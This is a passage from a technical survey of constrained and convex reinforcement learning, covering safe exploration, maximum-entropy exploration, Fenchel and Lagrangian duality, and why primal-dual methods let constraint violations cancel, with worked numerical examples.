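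An accuracy of 0.1 is also demanding, since it is a third of a percent of the largest possible total. At ε = 3, the leading term falls to 72 million episodes, but the second term is then 360 million. In the original theorem of Jin and colleagues, the second term is S⁴AH⁷/ε, which at ε = 0.1 is 900,000 times the leading one. Comparing only the leading terms can therefore be misleading. Ridel and Cohen designed their algorithm mainly to reduce the second term.

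### The price of exploring without a constraint

While exploring, VI-Zero favors the actions whose results are most uncertain, including harmful ones. In the two-route example, it tries both routes about equally often, so its expected harm is 0.25 per episode, above the limit of 0.2. In a rover task, it drives the rover into rocks until it can predict the result. ConRL also exceeds its limits at first, but its excess shrinks as its estimates improve, whereas VI-Zero's can continue until exploration ends.

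For the same reason, Miryoosefi and Jin give up regret guarantees. Suppose an agent explores for K of its N episodes and then follows its mixture. Each episode of exploration can lose a constant amount, and the mixture's error is of order 1/√K per episode, so the total loss is of order K + N/√K. This is smallest when K is of order N^(2/3), which makes the loss of order N^(2/3) too. Ignoring constants, the loss over a million episodes is 10,000, compared with 1,000 for a method whose regret grows as √N.

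Huang, Yang and Liang (2022), in *Safe Exploration Incurs Nearly No Additional Sample Complexity for Reward-free RL*, note that the method of Miryoosefi and Jin has no safety guarantee during exploration. They provide one that requires a baseline policy whose expected cost is at least κ below the limit. Their algorithm, SWEET, computes an upper bound U on the error in its current model's estimate of a policy's total reward or cost, whatever the reward or cost function. The agent runs only the baseline until the model is accurate enough to confirm that the baseline is safe by some margin. After that, it may run any policy whose estimated cost plus U is within the limit, and it picks the one with the largest U. With high probability, the expected cost stays within the limit in every episode.

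The agent must still learn about policies that are too dangerous to run on their own, because a later task may have a different constraint. SWEET does this by mixing them with the baseline policy. If an agent takes the fast route in a fifth of episodes and the safe route otherwise, expected harm cannot exceed 0.2 even if every fast trip causes harm of 1. SWEET would start with a smaller share of fast trips because its error bound is more conservative. Since U is concave, its value for a mixture that uses a dangerous policy with probability w is at least w times its value for that policy alone. Once U is small for all permitted mixtures, it is therefore also fairly small for the dangerous policies.

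The "nearly no additional" in the title refers to the dependence on S, A, H and ε. The bound also grows as 1/ρ², where ρ is the Slater margin of the exploration constraint. In the two-route example, ρ is 0.2, so safe exploration multiplies the bound by 25. If the later task has a different constraint with the same margin, the factor becomes 625. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning with Step-wise Violation Constraints* (2023) sets a less strict goal, in which the agent receives noisy safety costs while exploring and must keep its violations small.

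Even with safe exploration, the method of Miryoosefi and Jin could break the limit in its test episodes, because these run single best responses. SWEET's error bound U covers every reward and cost, so it also limits the error in each predicted measurement. Their algorithm could therefore update its weights from the model's predictions and skip the test episodes.

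## Objectives and constraints on the distribution of visited states

Most constraints so far have involved a few measurements, such as harm and reward. Other goals concern how an agent divides its time among all the states it can reach. A robot that maps a building should spend about the same time in every room, and an apprentice driver should meet the same situations as its teacher in the same proportions. For such goals, the convex function has to act on the whole occupancy measure. A convex MDP is the problem

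minimise f(x) over all occupancy measures x,

where f is convex and x is scaled to sum to 1, so that it gives the share of time spent in each state-action pair. If f is linear, this is the standard problem. Maximising a concave function of x is the same problem with the sign reversed, and part of the literature calls it concave utility reinforcement learning.

### Maximum-entropy exploration

Hazan, Kakade and colleagues (2018), in *Provably Efficient Maximum Entropy Exploration*, ask what an agent can usefully learn in an environment without any reward. One answer is a policy that spreads its visits as evenly as possible, as measured by the entropy

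H(x) = −Σ x(s) log x(s),

where x(s) is the share of time spent in state s. Entropy is 0 if the agent stays in one state and reaches its maximum, log S, if it visits all S states equally.

Entropy is concave in x, but Hazan and colleagues prove with a six-state example that it is not concave in the action probabilities. Averaging two policies' action probabilities does not average their visits, so the resulting policy's visits can have lower entropy than those of either original policy.

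The algorithm avoids this problem by mixing whole policies. It uses the Frank-Wolfe method, which in each round replaces a curved objective with a linear one given by its gradient.

- Estimate the state distribution x of the current mixed policy.
- Give each state a reward equal to the gradient of the objective at x. For entropy this is −log x(s) − 1.
- Run a reinforcement-learning solver on that reward. Add the policy it finds to the mixture with weight η, and scale the old weights by 1 − η.

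A state that takes up 10% of the agent's time has a reward of 1.3, and a state that takes up 80% has a reward of −0.8.

Suppose an agent chooses between two corridors at the start of each episode. The west corridor leads to rooms 1 and 2, and the agent spends half the episode in each. The east corridor leads to room 3, where it spends the whole episode. Entropy is highest if the agent goes west two thirds of the time. In the table, the agent starts from a policy that goes west 90% of the time, with η = 0.1. The table omits the −1 in the reward because it is the same for every state and does not affect the choice.

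| Round | Share going west | Reward, rooms 1 and 2 | Reward, room 3 | Better corridor | Entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 0.80 | 2.30 | east | 0.949 |
| 2 | 81% | 0.90 | 1.66 | east | 1.048 |
| 3 | 73% | 1.01 | 1.31 | east | 1.090 |
| 4 | 66% | 1.11 | 1.07 | west | 1.098 |
| 5 | 69% | 1.06 | 1.17 | east | 1.097 |
| 6 | 62% | 1.17 | 0.97 | west | 1.094 |

The reward for room 3 falls as the agent visits it more often, until the west corridor becomes the better choice. From then on the share stays near two thirds, and a smaller η would keep it closer to that value. The maximum entropy is log 3, or 1.099.

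For a smooth objective, whose gradient changes by at most β times the change in x, the shortfall after T rounds is at most

B e^(−ηT) + ηβ + solver and estimation errors,

where B bounds the gradient. The first term shrinks because the objective is concave, so a step of size η towards the best response closes at least a share η of the remaining gap, apart from the effect of curvature. The second term is that effect, which arises because the gradient goes out of date during the step. With η proportional to ε/β, about (β/ε) log(1/ε) rounds are enough, compared with order 1/ε² for ApproPO.

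This number does not depend on S unless β does. But entropy is not smooth, because its gradient grows without limit as x(s) approaches zero. Hazan and colleagues therefore replace log x(s) with log(x(s) + σ), where σ = ε/(20S), and the bound becomes (400S/ε²) log(10 log S/ε) rounds. For 100 states and ε = 0.1, that is 24 million calls to the solver. The corridor example came within 0.001 of the maximum after three updates, so the worst-case bound can be far higher than the number of rounds needed in practice.

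### The Fenchel conjugate and the cost player

In *Reward is Enough for Convex MDPs*, Zahavy, Desjardins and colleagues (2021) show that this method, ApproPO and several imitation algorithms all play the same kind of game. The game is built on the Fenchel conjugate of f,

f*(θ) = max over y of θ · y − f(y).

Among all planes with slope θ that lie on or below the graph of f, the highest is θ · x − f*(θ). A convex function (with a closed graph, as here) is the upper envelope of these planes:

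f(x) = max over θ of θ · x − f*(θ).

Where f is smooth, the maximising θ is the gradient of f at x. If f(x) = x², the conjugate is θ²/4. At x = 3 the maximising θ is 6, and the line 6x − 9 touches the curve at (3, 9). The earlier formula for the distance to a target set C is a special case in which the conjugate is the support function of C.

Minimising f(x) is therefore the same as solving

min over x of max over θ of θ · x − f*(θ).

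The cost player chooses θ, which assigns a cost to each state-action pair, and the policy player chooses x. Once θ is fixed, the policy player faces a standard problem with reward −θ(s, a). After K rounds, the average occupancy measure x̄ satisfies

f(x̄) ≤ min f + the policy player's average regret + the cost player's average regret.

The proof is similar to ApproPO's but has a second regret term, because the policy player no longer has to find a best response in every round.

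The algorithm depends on the strategy each player uses. A cost player that follows the leader chooses the θ that would have done best over all earlier rounds. This θ is the gradient of f at the average occupancy so far, so pairing this cost player with a best-responding policy player gives Frank-Wolfe. A cost player that uses online gradient descent on the distance to C gives ApproPO.

For imitation, f can be half the squared distance between x and the expert's occupancy measure x_E. The gradient is x − x_E, so the reward for each state-action pair is the expert's share of time there minus the agent's. If the expert divides its time 50/30/20 among three lanes and the agent has so far divided its time 70/10/20, the next reward is −0.2 for the first lane, 0.2 for the second and 0 for the third. Zahavy and colleagues identify this scheme with the projection algorithm that Abbeel and Ng proposed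 in 2004. A second algorithm by Abbeel and Ng is the version of Frank-Wolfe that recalculates all mixture weights each round. Its error shrinks by a constant factor per round, which explains why it did better in their experiments.

Matching the occupancy measure is more demanding than matching a few features, but it protects against a wrong choice of features. If the absolute differences between the entries of x and x_E sum to 0.1, the expected rewards per step of agent and expert differ by at most 0.05 under any reward function with values between 0 and 1. However, the learner has to estimate from demonstrations what share of the time the expert spends in each state-action pair.

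The framework also links two seemingly unrelated deep-learning methods. GAIL, an imitation method, trains a classifier to distinguish the agent's states from the expert's and penalises the agent for visiting states that the classifier can identify as the agent's. DIAYN trains a set of policies, called skills, and rewards each for visiting states from which a classifier can recognise it. Zahavy and colleagues show that both methods use the same function, the average divergence between each policy's state distribution and the distribution of all the policies combined. GAIL minimises this function, which is a convex MDP, but DIAYN maximises it, so the guarantee does not apply to DIAYN.

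Solving each round's problem almost exactly wastes samples. The paper's bounds for a policy player that does this are of order 1/ε³ or 1/ε⁴, depending on the cost player's regret. UCRL2, an optimistic algorithm for one long run, can instead treat the changing rewards as a single learning problem. It then needs about D²S²A/ε² steps, where D is the number of steps it takes to get from any state to any other. This bound also grows as 1/δ² in the failure probability δ, so δ = 0.05 multiplies it by 400. Zahavy and colleagues expect that logarithmic growth in 1/δ would be enough.

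These bounds assume that the cost player receives the exact occupancy measure of each policy. In practice, the player must estimate it from episodes, and collecting new ones for every policy brings the total back to order 1/ε³. Zahavy and colleagues conjectured that reusing old episodes to learn the transition probabilities would restore the 1/ε² rate. Moreno and others reached that rate for tabular problems in 2025.

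### Whether a scalar reward suffices

The title of the paper by Zahavy and colleagues echoes a well-known claim that maximising one cumulative reward is enough to express any goal. Their results support part of this claim by showing that any algorithm that solves the standard problem can also solve a convex MDP, because it receives an ordinary scalar reward in each round of the game.

However, they also prove that for some convex functions f, no fixed reward has the same optimal policies as f. This is because every fixed reward has a deterministic optimal policy, but f may be minimised only by stochastic policies. In the corridor example, the gradient at the optimum gives all three rooms the same reward, so always going west is just as optimal as going west two thirds of the time. The multiplier of 1.6 in the two-route example likewise failed to single out the right policy.

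Letting the reward depend on the episode's history would not help, because a mixture still could not score higher than its best component.

The reward that works changes with the states the agent has already visited. The reward for room 3 was 2.30 when the agent had neglected the room and 1.07 three rounds later, although nothing in the building had changed. The designer still has to specify f, from which the game computes the rewards, because a scalar reward is enough to direct the solver's next step but not to express the goal.

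### Double duality for convex constraints

A designer may want to minimise f(x) subject to a convex constraint g(x) ≤ 0, for instance to reach a goal quickly while keeping visits close to an expert's. The standard approach adds λg(x) to the objective and lets the cost player choose the multiplier λ ≥ 0. Both f and g are curved, so the policy player does not yet have a scalar reward. Writing g as an envelope of planes with slopes v turns the added term into λ(v · x − g*(v)). The cost player now chooses both λ and v, but the term is not concave in them because it multiplies one by the other. Zahavy and colleagues replace the product λv with a single variable β, which gives β · x − λg*(β/λ). This is concave in β and λ together.

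Li, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *Double Duality*, turn this combination of Lagrangian and Fenchel duality into a learning algorithm with bounds on both regret and violation. To handle large or continuous state spaces, they let f and g depend on the expected values of d known features at each step, instead of on the full table of visits. In measurement-vector notation, the game is

min over policies π of max over θ, β and λ of (θ + β) · z̄(π) − f*(θ) − λg*(β/λ),

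where z̄(π) lists the expected features at all H steps. In each episode, the algorithm adjusts θ, β and λ by gradient ascent and uses θ + β as the cost of each feature. An optimistic planner then picks the policy and transition model with the lowest total cost among all models consistent with the data, and the agent runs that policy.

The method needs some policy π′ that satisfies the constraint with room to spare, g(z̄(π′)) < 0, though the learner need not know which policy it is. This Slater condition limits the optimal multiplier. At the optimal multiplier λ*, no policy can have a lower combined cost than the constrained optimum, so f(π′) + λ*g(π′) is at least f(π*). Hence

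λ* ≤ Γ = (f(π′) − f(π*)) / (−g(π′)).

The cost player can restrict its search to multipliers between 0 and Γ. In the two-route example, f is the negative of the reward and π′ is the safe route. The safe route earns 0.32 less than the optimum and leaves a slack of 0.2, so Γ = 0.32/0.2 = 1.6, which equals λ*.

A cap this tight would be a problem, because the cost player needs to be able to penalize a violation at a rate above λ*. Always taking the fast route earns 0.48 more than the optimum and exceeds the limit by 0.3. At a rate of 1.6, the penalty for the excess is exactly 0.48, so with this cap the violating policy and the optimum score the same in the game. If the cap is 2Γ, the penalty is twice the gain. Li and colleagues note that an upper bound on Γ is enough in practice, and a designer should choose a bound well above Γ.

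The proofs cover two kinds of environment. In the first, the next state is an unknown linear function of known features plus Gaussian noise. In the second, a low-rank MDP, transition probabilities are inner products of two unknown feature maps, and the learner has a finite list of candidate maps that includes the true ones. After T episodes, regret and constraint violation are both at most of order √T, up to logarithmic factors, so order 1/ε² episodes bring the average policy within ε of the optimum and of satisfying the constraint. The violation bound applies only to g at the average measurement vector, so violations in some episodes can be offset by other episodes.

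The main weakness is computation. Finding the best pair of policy and model is NP-hard in general, and Li and colleagues assume an oracle that does it. The low-rank case also needs an oracle to fit the model. The bound on the number of episodes therefore doesn't limit the computing time between them.

### Linear models without a planning oracle

Lin, Magd and Vaswani (2026), in *Provably Efficient Concave Utility Reinforcement Learning with Linear Function Approximation*, remove the planning oracle for a narrower class of environments. In a bilinear MDP the transition probabilities have the form

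p(s′ | s, a) = φ(s, a) · Mψ(s′),

where the learner knows the feature vectors φ and ψ but not the matrix M. The probability of reaching state s at step h is then the inner product of Mψ(s) with the expected value of φ at step h − 1. To know how often a policy visits any state, the algorithm only has to estimate M and one average feature vector per step, however many states there are.

Their algorithm, OCUPO, takes the gradient of the utility F at the current policy's occupancy measure as a temporary reward. Frank-Wolfe uses the gradient at the average of all policies so far. The current policy's gradient works too, because F is concave:

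F(x*) − F(xₖ) ≤ ∇F(xₖ) · (x* − xₖ).

The shortfall in utility in round k is therefore at most the shortfall in the temporary reward. OCUPO estimates the value of each action under that reward, adding a bonus for rarely seen features. It then slightly raises the probability of high-value actions instead of solving for a best response.

The on-policy version collects a new batch of episodes in every round. The number of rounds grows as 1/ε², and the size of each batch grows in proportion to the number of rounds, so the total number of episodes grows as 1/ε⁴. Improving the accuracy tenfold therefore requires 10,000 times as many episodes.

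The off-policy version runs one episode per round and keeps all the old ones. Because the old episodes were generated by earlier policies, averaging their features would not describe the current policy. The algorithm works backwards from step h, using regression on the stored transitions to predict the current policy's features at step h from each earlier state. This reduces the total number of episodes to order 1/ε², up to an error that does not shrink with more data. The estimates have to hold for every policy that the algorithm might produce, so the algorithm projects the policy onto a limited class after each update. The error arises because this projection may lose some utility.

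Lin and colleagues extend the off-policy result to linear MDPs, where ψ is unknown as well, with the same dependence on ε. All the results require that

- F is a sum over steps of concave functions that are Lipschitz and smooth;
- each coordinate of the gradient depends only on the matching coordinate of the occupancy measure, or on a bounded number of coordinates;
- for the off-policy versions, the policy class is small enough to cover with a fine grid, and the regret bound for policy updates survives the projection up to a fixed error per round.

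Policies that are log-linear in known features satisfy the last condition, though preparing the projection can take one pass over all state-action pairs. The agent does not need initial data that cover the environment.

Smoothness again matters most for entropy. Lin and colleagues add a constant τ to every visit frequency, which makes the smoothness constant 1/τ. The off-policy bound contains the square of this constant and the on-policy bound contains its fourth power, so τ = 0.01 gives factors of up to 10,000 and 100 million. A larger τ improves the bounds but can make the utility a poor measure of how evenly the agent covers the states. If an agent spreads its time over a million states, every visit frequency is far below 0.01, and the smoothed utility is so close to linear that it barely distinguishes even coverage from moderately uneven coverage.

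Constraints enter only as penalties in F, such as a penalty for spending too long in a dangerous state. The theorem then bounds the shortfall in penalised utility. How far a policy exceeds the limit depends on the size of the penalty, whereas Li and colleagues bound the constraint violation directly.

All these methods also assume that the designer has specified the right utility. In *Robust General Utility for Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Wu and colleagues (2026) allow for mistakes by letting an opponent choose the worst utility from a set of plausible ones. Constrained reinforcement learning is the special case where the opponent chooses the multipliers. Their algorithm searches over the policy's parameters. The problem is not convex in those parameters, so they prove convergence only to a stationary point, which may not be the best policy.

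### Average visits and single runs

Mutti, De Santi and colleagues (2022), in *Challenging Common Assumptions in Convex Reinforcement Learning*, object that f(x) describes an average over infinitely many episodes, while an agent may run only once. This matters when f is curved but not when it is linear, because the expected total over one episode then equals the total for the average visits.

Suppose a robot patrols a north and a south room, and flips a coin at the start of each run to choose which room to stay in. If it spends the first run in the north room and the second in the south room, its visits averaged over both runs have an entropy of 0.693, the maximum, but each run has an entropy of 0. A second robot that changes rooms halfway through every run has the same average visits, but each of its runs has an entropy of 0.693. Any function of the average visits therefore has the same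 value for both robots.

The same happens with constraints. Suppose neither room should take up more than 60% of the time. The constraint is then g ≤ 0, where g is the larger of the two rooms' shares minus 0.6. At the coin-flipping robot's average visits, g is −0.1, so the constraint holds, but in every run g is 0.4, which violates it. By Jensen's inequality, a convex g is never larger at the average visits than it is on average over runs, so when the usual formulation errs, it permits too much. ConRL's proof bounds g separately for each episode's policy, which does not help here because the runs differ under the same policy.

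According to Mutti and colleagues, the gap affects imitation, entropy maximisation, risk-averse objectives and skill discovery, but not rewards with linear constraints. With linear constraints, the expected cost stays the same, but a single run can still exceed the limit.

The visits in a single run can differ from the average over runs, especially under the mixed policies that Frank-Wolfe and ApproPO return, because these draw one policy and follow it for the whole episode. In the corridor example, the best mixture's visits have an entropy of 1.099 when averaged over runs. A run through the west corridor has an entropy of 0.693 and a run through the east corridor has 0, so the average entropy of a single run is 0.462. Converting a mixture into a single stationary policy does not always help. For the coin-flipping robot, the conversion returns a policy that stays in whichever room it starts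 in.

How serious the objection is depends on the number of runs n that count together. For the coin-flipping robot, the expected entropy of the pooled visits is 0 for one run, 0.35 for two and 0.54 for four, and it approaches 0.693 as n grows. Mutti and colleagues prove that optimising the average instead of the n-run objective loses at most

4LT √(2S log(4T/δ) / n),

where T is now the length of a run and L is the Lipschitz constant of f. This bound shows that the gap disappears eventually, but it does not show that the gap is large for small n. With 64 states, 30 steps, L = 1 and δ = 0.05, it exceeds the largest possible loss, which is 2, until n reaches about 3.6 million. The evidence for a real loss comes from examples like the patrol and from the numerical experiments of Mutti and colleagues.

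For some uses, the designer wants to optimise the average. An agent that explores to collect training data should cover the environment over the whole dataset, but not necessarily in each episode. The same holds for a large fleet of robots that run one policy at the same time. If the agent has one very long run in which it can always return to earlier states, Cheung's TFW-UCRL2 already optimises the average of that run. The objection applies fully to the cases that Mutti and colleagues mention, such as a trading strategy, a self-driving car or a patient's treatment, where a good run does not make up for a bad one.

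The remedy is to optimise the expected value of f over single runs. This restores a fixed scalar reward, since we can treat the whole history of a run as the state and give −f of the run's visits as a reward at the end. But the best action may depend on where the agent has already been, so a policy based only on the current state may not be enough. The number of histories also grows exponentially with the length of the run. With two rooms and two actions, there are already about 10¹⁸ possible histories after 30 steps.

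## Lagrangian methods and violations that cancel out

Before each episode, ConRL solves a linear program with one unknown for every combination of state, action and step. This is too slow for large problems, and a neural-network policy doesn't have a separate entry for each combination. Most practical methods, such as RCPO, instead subtract a weighted cost from the reward and adjust the weight as they learn. Lagrangian duality shows that a suitable weight exists and how large it can be. It also helps explain why the individual policies produced during learning can keep violating a limit that they satisfy on average.

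### The Lagrangian and its dual

Write V(π) for the expected reward of a policy π and Cᵢ(π) for its expected total of cost i, which may not exceed τᵢ. The Lagrangian of the CMDP is

L(π, λ) = V(π) − Σ λᵢ (Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ), with multipliers λᵢ ≥ 0.

Suppose the agent picks π to maximise L and an opponent then picks λ to minimise it. If π breaks a limit, the opponent can push L down without bound by raising that limit's multiplier. If π meets every limit, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which makes L equal to V(π). The agent's best choice is therefore the constrained optimum, with value V*.

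The dual problem reverses the order. The opponent picks λ first and wants to minimise the dual function

D(λ) = max over π of L(π, λ).

Computing D(λ) is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem with the reward r − Σ λᵢcᵢ. D is convex because it is the maximum of functions that are linear in λ, one for each policy. It is never below V* because the penalty terms cannot lower the score of a policy that meets the limits. In the two-route example, the safe route has reward 0.2 and harm 0, the fast route has reward 1 and harm 0.5, and the harm limit is 0.2. D(λ) falls as 1 − 0.3λ until λ = 1.6, then rises as 0.2 + 0.2λ. Its minimum is 0.52, which equals V*, so the duality gap is zero.

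### Why the gap is zero

Standard duality theorems assume a concave objective, but expected reward is not concave in the action probabilities. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proved that the duality gap is still zero. The proof is based on how the best attainable reward, P(τ), changes with the constraint limits τ.

Suppose π₁ is optimal for one list of limits and π₂ for another. Averaging their occupancy measures gives the occupancy measure of a third policy, whose reward and costs are the averages of theirs. This policy meets the averaged limits, so P at the averaged limits is at least the average of P at the two original lists. Therefore P is concave.

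A concave function lies on or below its tangent. Take the tangent at the actual limits and call its slopes λ*. No policy can earn more than P allows for limits equal to that policy's own costs, so every policy satisfies

V(π) ≤ V* + Σ λᵢ* (Cᵢ(π) − τᵢ).

Moving the sum to the left gives L(π, λ*) ≤ V* for every π, so D(λ*) ≤ V*. Since D is never below V*, D(λ*) = V*. In the two-route example, P is 0.2 + 1.6τ for limits up to 0.5, and its slope, 1.6, is the multiplier.

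Paternain and colleagues also cover neural-network policies. If the network can match any policy to within ε in every state, the shares of time spent in each state-action pair change by at most ε/(1 − γ) in total. With ε = 0.001 and γ = 0.99, that is 0.1, enough to change an expected total by 5% of its maximum. Long horizons therefore need a very accurate network. They also prove only that good parameters exist, and training may not find them.

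The averaging step needs fixed transition probabilities, because the stationary policy that reproduces a mixture depends on them. *Rectified Robust Policy Optimization for Model-Uncertain Constrained Reinforcement Learning without Strong Duality* (2025) gives an example with a positive duality gap, in which the transition probabilities are known only to lie in a range and the policy is judged by the worst case. A single stationary policy may not reproduce the mixture across the whole range. The gap disappears when the range shrinks to a point.

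A zero duality gap means that the constrained problem and its dual have the same optimal value, but a policy that maximises the Lagrangian may not solve the constrained problem. At λ = 1.6, both routes and all their mixtures maximise the Lagrangian, yet most of them either break the limit or earn less reward than the limit allows. A zero gap therefore does not reduce constrained learning to ordinary learning plus a search for the right multipliers, although *State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (2021) observes that it appears to.

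### The Slater margin and the size of the multiplier

The Slater condition requires a policy π₀ that leaves slack of at least ρ in every constraint. For finite tables the gap is zero without it, because linear programs have no gap whenever some policy meets the limits. In continuous or curved problems, the condition ensures that P has a tangent with finite slopes. In every case it limits how large the multipliers can be, as it did in the method of Li and colleagues. Putting π₀ into the tangent inequality gives V(π₀) ≤ V* − ρ Σ λᵢ*, and hence

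Σ λᵢ* ≤ (V* − V(π₀)) / ρ ≤ H/ρ

for episodes of H steps with rewards between 0 and 1. A multiplier is the reward that the agent gains per unit of relaxed limit. If it were larger than this, giving up the slack of π₀ would gain more reward than there is to gain.

In the two-route example, the rewards span 0.8 and the safe route leaves slack of 0.2, so the bound is 4. The true multiplier is 1.6. The bound can be much looser. If the harm limit were 0.01, the bound would rise to 80, but the multiplier would still be 1.6.

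### An optimistic primal-dual algorithm

Efroni and colleagues combine the Lagrangian with optimistic exploration in an algorithm called OptPrimalDual-CMDP, which updates the policy (the primal variable) and the multipliers (the dual variables) together. Each episode k has five steps, written here for rewards, whereas the original algorithm minimises costs.

- Estimate rewards, costs and transition probabilities from past data. Add an exploration bonus to the rewards and subtract it from the costs.
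- Evaluate the current policy πₖ in this model. For each state, action and step, this gives a score Qₖ(s, a), the expected reward still to come minus λᵢ times each expected cost still to come.
- Set πₖ₊₁(a | s) proportional to πₖ(a | s) · exp(ηQₖ(s, a)), where η is a step size.
- Add β(C̃ᵢ(πₖ) − τᵢ) to each multiplier, where C̃ᵢ is the planned cost and β another step size. Then clip the multiplier to the range from 0 to a cap B.
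- Run πₖ for one episode and store the data.

Each update changes the policy only a little. With λ = 0 and η = 0.1, one update raises the fast route's share from 50% to 52%. According to *Last-Iterate Convergence for Constrained MDPs* (Lu, Lin and colleagues, 2026), Ding and others proposed a method of the same kind in 2020, using natural policy gradient to update the policy.

Evaluating a policy takes much less computation than solving a linear program. It also lets the algorithm truncate planned totals to the possible range when the bonuses push them outside it. Efroni and colleagues did not see how to build this truncation into a linear program. ConRL lacks it, so its planned totals can reach order H².

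Their OptDual-CMDP replaces the small policy step with a full best response, chosen over all policies and all plausible transition probabilities. After K episodes, both algorithms have regret and violation of order H²√K, times factors that depend on the size of the environment, the number of constraints and the cap.

### From one inequality to two bounds

For a single constraint, the proof adds up the regrets of two players. The policy player's regret bounds the sum of L(π*, λₖ) − L(πₖ, λₖ). Since π* meets the limit, L(π*, λₖ) is at least V*. The multiplier player's regret bounds the sum of (λ − λₖ)(C(πₖ) − τ) for any fixed λ between 0 and B. In the total, the terms with λₖ cancel, which leaves

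Σ (V* − V(πₖ)) + λ Σ (C(πₖ) − τ) ≤ R for every λ from 0 to B.

R contains both regrets and the estimation errors, each of which grows as √K up to logarithmic factors. *Primal-Dual Sample Complexity Bounds for Constrained Markov Decision Processes with Multiple Constraints* (2025) divides the same kind of inequality by the number of rounds to get a bound for the mixed policy.

Setting λ = 0 gives the regret bound immediately. The violation takes another step, because the first sum may be very negative if the learner earns extra reward by breaking the limit. The tangent inequality says how much extra it can earn, at most λ* per unit of excess. Setting λ = B therefore gives

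(B − λ*) · violation ≤ R.

The cap has to exceed λ* by a clear margin. In the two-route example, the inequality limits the violation to at most R/2.4 when B = 4, but sets no limit when B = 1.6.

Efroni and colleagues set the cap at (V* − V(π₀))/ρ. If π₀ is the safe route, this is exactly 1.6, the same tight cap as Γ in Li and colleagues' method. Even with exact evaluations, a learner that starts from an even split would raise the multiplier to 1.6 and then keep breaking the limit. Efroni and colleagues note that a higher cap also works, and later proofs allow a larger margin. For example, *Global Convergence for Average Reward Constrained MDPs with Primal-Dual Actor Critic Algorithm* (2025) compares the multipliers with 2/ρ.

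The argument also works only if the reward function is the same in every episode. *Near-Optimal Primal-Dual Algorithm for Learning Linear Mixture CMDPs with Adversarial Rewards* (2026) points out that if rewards change, each episode has its own constrained optimum, so the learner's regret has to be measured against a sequence of policies.

### How violations cancel

The violation bound covers only the signed sum of the violations. Suppose a learner in the two-route example plays a best response to each multiplier. When the multiplier is 1.5, it takes the fast route, which scores 0.25, over the safe route, which scores 0.2. When the multiplier is 1.7, it takes the safe route because the fast route scores only 0.15. The table starts with a multiplier of 1.5 and uses a step size of 2/3.

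| Episode | Multiplier | Route | Harm minus limit | Violation so far | Strong violation so far |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.50 | fast | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| 2 | 1.70 | safe | −0.2 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| 3 | 1.57 | fast | 0.3 | 0.4 | 0.6 |
| 4 | 1.77 | safe | −0.2 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| 5 | 1.63 | safe | −0.2 | 0 | 0.6 |

The multiplier is then back at 1.5 and the cycle repeats. After ten episodes, four fast and six safe, the violation is zero but the strong violation is 1.2. The strong violation keeps growing by 0.12 per episode on average.

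This happens because each update adds the step size times the signed excess to the multiplier. Unless the multiplier is clipped, it is therefore a running total of the violation, and keeping it within bounds controls only that total. A smaller step size keeps the multiplier closer to 1.6, but every episode still uses one pure route.

Methods that solve the full constrained problem before each episode avoid this cycle. Efroni and colleagues proved strong bounds of order √K for their two linear-programming algorithms but left open whether a Lagrangian method could achieve any strong bound that grows more slowly than K.

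### Damping the oscillation

Gradual policy updates do not remove the swings. Suppose the primal-dual learner knows the two routes exactly and uses a step size of 0.1 for both updates. In a linear approximation near the balance point of 40% fast trips and a multiplier of 1.6, each full swing takes about 256 episodes, and its size grows by roughly 0.03% per episode. When the policy reaches 40%, the multiplier is still too high or too low, so the policy overshoots. By the time the multiplier returns to 1.6, the policy is already past 40%.

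Müller, Alatur and colleagues (2024), in *Truly No-Regret Learning in Constrained MDPs*, answered the open question by changing the game. They add

α · (entropy of the policy + ½ Σ λᵢ²)

to the Lagrangian, where α is a small weight. The agent now gains from keeping its choices random, and the opponent pays for large multipliers. In the updates, each action's score gains −α log πₖ(a | s), and the multiplier shrinks by a factor of 1 − ηα before each step. Both changes act like friction. With α = 0.01 in the two-route example, the swings shrink by about 0.07% per episode and halve in about 1,000 episodes.

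The friction also shifts the point where the learner settles. At that point, harm exceeds the limit by exactly α times the multiplier, or 0.016 for α = 0.01, and the learner takes the fast route 43% of the time. A smaller α reduces this error but damps the swings more slowly. It also requires a smaller step size, because large steps make the swings grow faster than the friction shrinks them.

The proof tracks one distance Φₖ, which adds the divergence between the current policy and the regularised optimum to half the squared distance between the multipliers. Each episode shrinks Φₖ by the factor 1 − ηα and adds a small error that depends on the step size. Müller and colleagues then show that the excess over any limit is at most of order

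√Φₖ + αB + 1/B.

The last term arises because there can be several constraints, and it forces the cap B to grow as the target accuracy tightens. With all three quantities tuned to K, both strong regret and strong violation are of order K^0.93.

This was the first such bound for a primal-dual algorithm, but the rate is very slow. The average strong violation per episode falls as K^(−1/14), so reducing it tenfold takes 10¹⁴ times as many episodes. The bound still implies that, for any fixed ε > 0, the share of episodes with an excess above ε tends to zero, which a bound on the signed sum does not imply.

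Müller and colleagues tested the algorithm on a randomly generated problem with five states, five actions and five steps. They made the constraint conflict with the reward, because rewards and constraints drawn independently at random seldom conflict enough to cause oscillation. The unregularised algorithm of Efroni and colleagues kept oscillating and violating the constraint, while the regularised one stabilised. The unregularised algorithm did better on the signed sums. Changing its learning rate altered the frequency of the oscillations but not their size. The experiment shows that cancellation happens in practice, but the environment is tiny, and the regularised algorithm needed hand-tuned parameters because the theorem's parameters take many episodes to show a benefit.

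*Near-Constant Strong Violation and Last-Iterate Convergence for Online CMDPs* (Zuo, Wang and He, 2026) lists the main improvements in rates that followed. Kitamura and others improved the exponent to 6/7 in 2024. In 2025 Stradi and others, and separately Zhu and others, reached √K for both strong totals, but without a guarantee for the last policy.

Zuo and colleagues combine regularisation with a safety margin. Their algorithm, FlexDOME, tightens each limit by an amount that shrinks over time, but no faster than the learner's errors. The margin can't shrink faster because under the strong sum it has to cover the errors in every episode, whereas under the signed sum it would only have to offset their total. Strong violation then stays constant up to logarithmic factors, and strong regret is of order K^(5/6). Over a million episodes, ignoring constants, that is a regret of 100,000, compared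 with 1,000 for a √K method, so the learner gives up some reward in exchange for safety and a last policy that converges.

### Making the final policy good

The standard theorems apply to the mixed policy over all episodes, but practitioners usually deploy the last policy. Without damping, the last policy depends on where in the cycle training stops. In the table above, training produces the safe route if it stops after episode 5 and the fast route if it stops after episode 6. Last-iterate theorems bound the reward and the violations of the last policy.

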